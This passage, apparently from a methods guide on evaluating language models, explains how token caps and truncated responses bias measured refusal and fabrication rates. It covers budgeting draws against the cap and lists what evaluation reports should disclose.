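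The study's main scores use only first attempts. In a follow-up experiment, Zhang and colleagues retried some failed requests and reported those results separately, so that successful retries would not replace failures in the main scores.

An evaluator can compare the ranges from a refusal or fabrication test in the same way. If one model's highest possible rate is below another's lowest possible rate, truncation can't have caused the difference, although random error might have.

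### Choosing k and the cap together

If the total number of tokens is fixed, a higher cap allows fewer draws, but the reduction is often smaller than the change in the cap suggests because many responses end before reaching it. If L is the length of a complete response and C is the cap, the average number of tokens used per draw is the mean of min(L, C).

An evaluator can estimate this cost with a pilot run under a high cap. Suppose the test has 50 prompts, and the pilot takes two draws on each under a cap of 8,192 tokens. Sixty of the 100 responses are about 300 tokens long, 30 are about 1,000, nine are about 3,000 and one reaches the cap. If a million tokens remain for the main test, the options are:

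| Cap | Average tokens per draw | Draws for a million tokens | Truncated draws | Standard error if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 385 | about 2,600 | 40% | up to 0.6 points |
| 1,024 | 582 | about 1,720 | 10% | up to 0.7 points |
| 4,096 | 791 | about 1,260 | 1% | up to 0.8 points |
| 8,192 | 832 | about 1,200 | 1% | up to 0.9 points |

Raising the cap from 512 to 4,096 tokens roughly doubles the cost of a draw. The standard error grows by about a quarter of a point, but the share of truncated draws falls by 39 points. Raising the cap again to 8,192 would add another 5% to the cost, and no more of the pilot responses would have finished. The evaluator would therefore choose 4,096 and take 25 draws per prompt.

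Choosing k first could lead to a much worse design. Fifty draws on each of 50 prompts would leave 400 tokens per draw. The cap would then have to drop to about 512 tokens, which would cut off 40% of responses.

The pilot should include every model in the comparison. The evaluator should use the response lengths to set the cap before looking at the behaviour rates. Otherwise they might, even unintentionally, choose the cap that gives the result they expected.

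A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of the truncation rate. One truncated response out of 100 is consistent with a rate of up to about 5%, so the evaluator has to measure truncation again in the main test. If fabrications appear in 0.1% of draws and another 1% are unresolved, the fabrication rate in the sample could be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.1%. Continuing the few truncated responses is then a better use of tokens than taking more draws.

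### What to report

Studies often report the cap but not how many responses reached it. Althoubi used a cap of 32,768 tokens and reported each accuracy next to the answer rate, the share of responses with a usable answer. If missing answers count as wrong, readers can calculate the range of possible accuracy from these two figures. For example, if accuracy is 80% and the answer rate is 95%, accuracy could have been at most 85% with no answers missing.

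A report also needs to explain any exclusions. When measuring how often wrong answers agreed, Althoubi left out multiple-choice responses that the grading software couldn't match to an option. Before this exclusion, one model appeared to give 20 different answers on a test with four options. The exclusion makes sense for measuring agreement among valid answers, but it could bias a refusal rate, because some unmatched responses might be refusals.

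For a refusal or fabrication test, readers need to know:

- the number of prompts, how the evaluator chose them, and k for each prompt;
- the model version, the dates of the draws, the system prompt, the temperature and the reasoning setting;
- the token cap, whether reasoning counts toward it, and any later limit on the text that the judge reads;
- the truncation rate for each model, with separate figures for refusals and other responses;
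- the number of empty responses, failed requests and unreadable verdicts;
- the rule for scoring each kind of incomplete response, and whether the evaluator retried or continued any of them;
- the judge's instructions and its measured error rates;
- the confidence interval, and whether it applies only to these prompts or to a wider population.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson also recommend reporting results at several caps, which takes no new draws if the evaluator has saved long responses.

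Most importantly, the report should give four counts: finished draws with the behaviour, finished draws without it, truncated draws that already show it, and truncated draws that don't. Readers can then apply whichever scoring rule fits their purpose. For the example at the start of this section, the report could say: "Of 200 draws, 18 finished with a fabrication and 122 finished without one. The other 60 reached the cap without a visible fabrication, so the rate for complete responses is between 9% and 39%, before accounting for sampling error."
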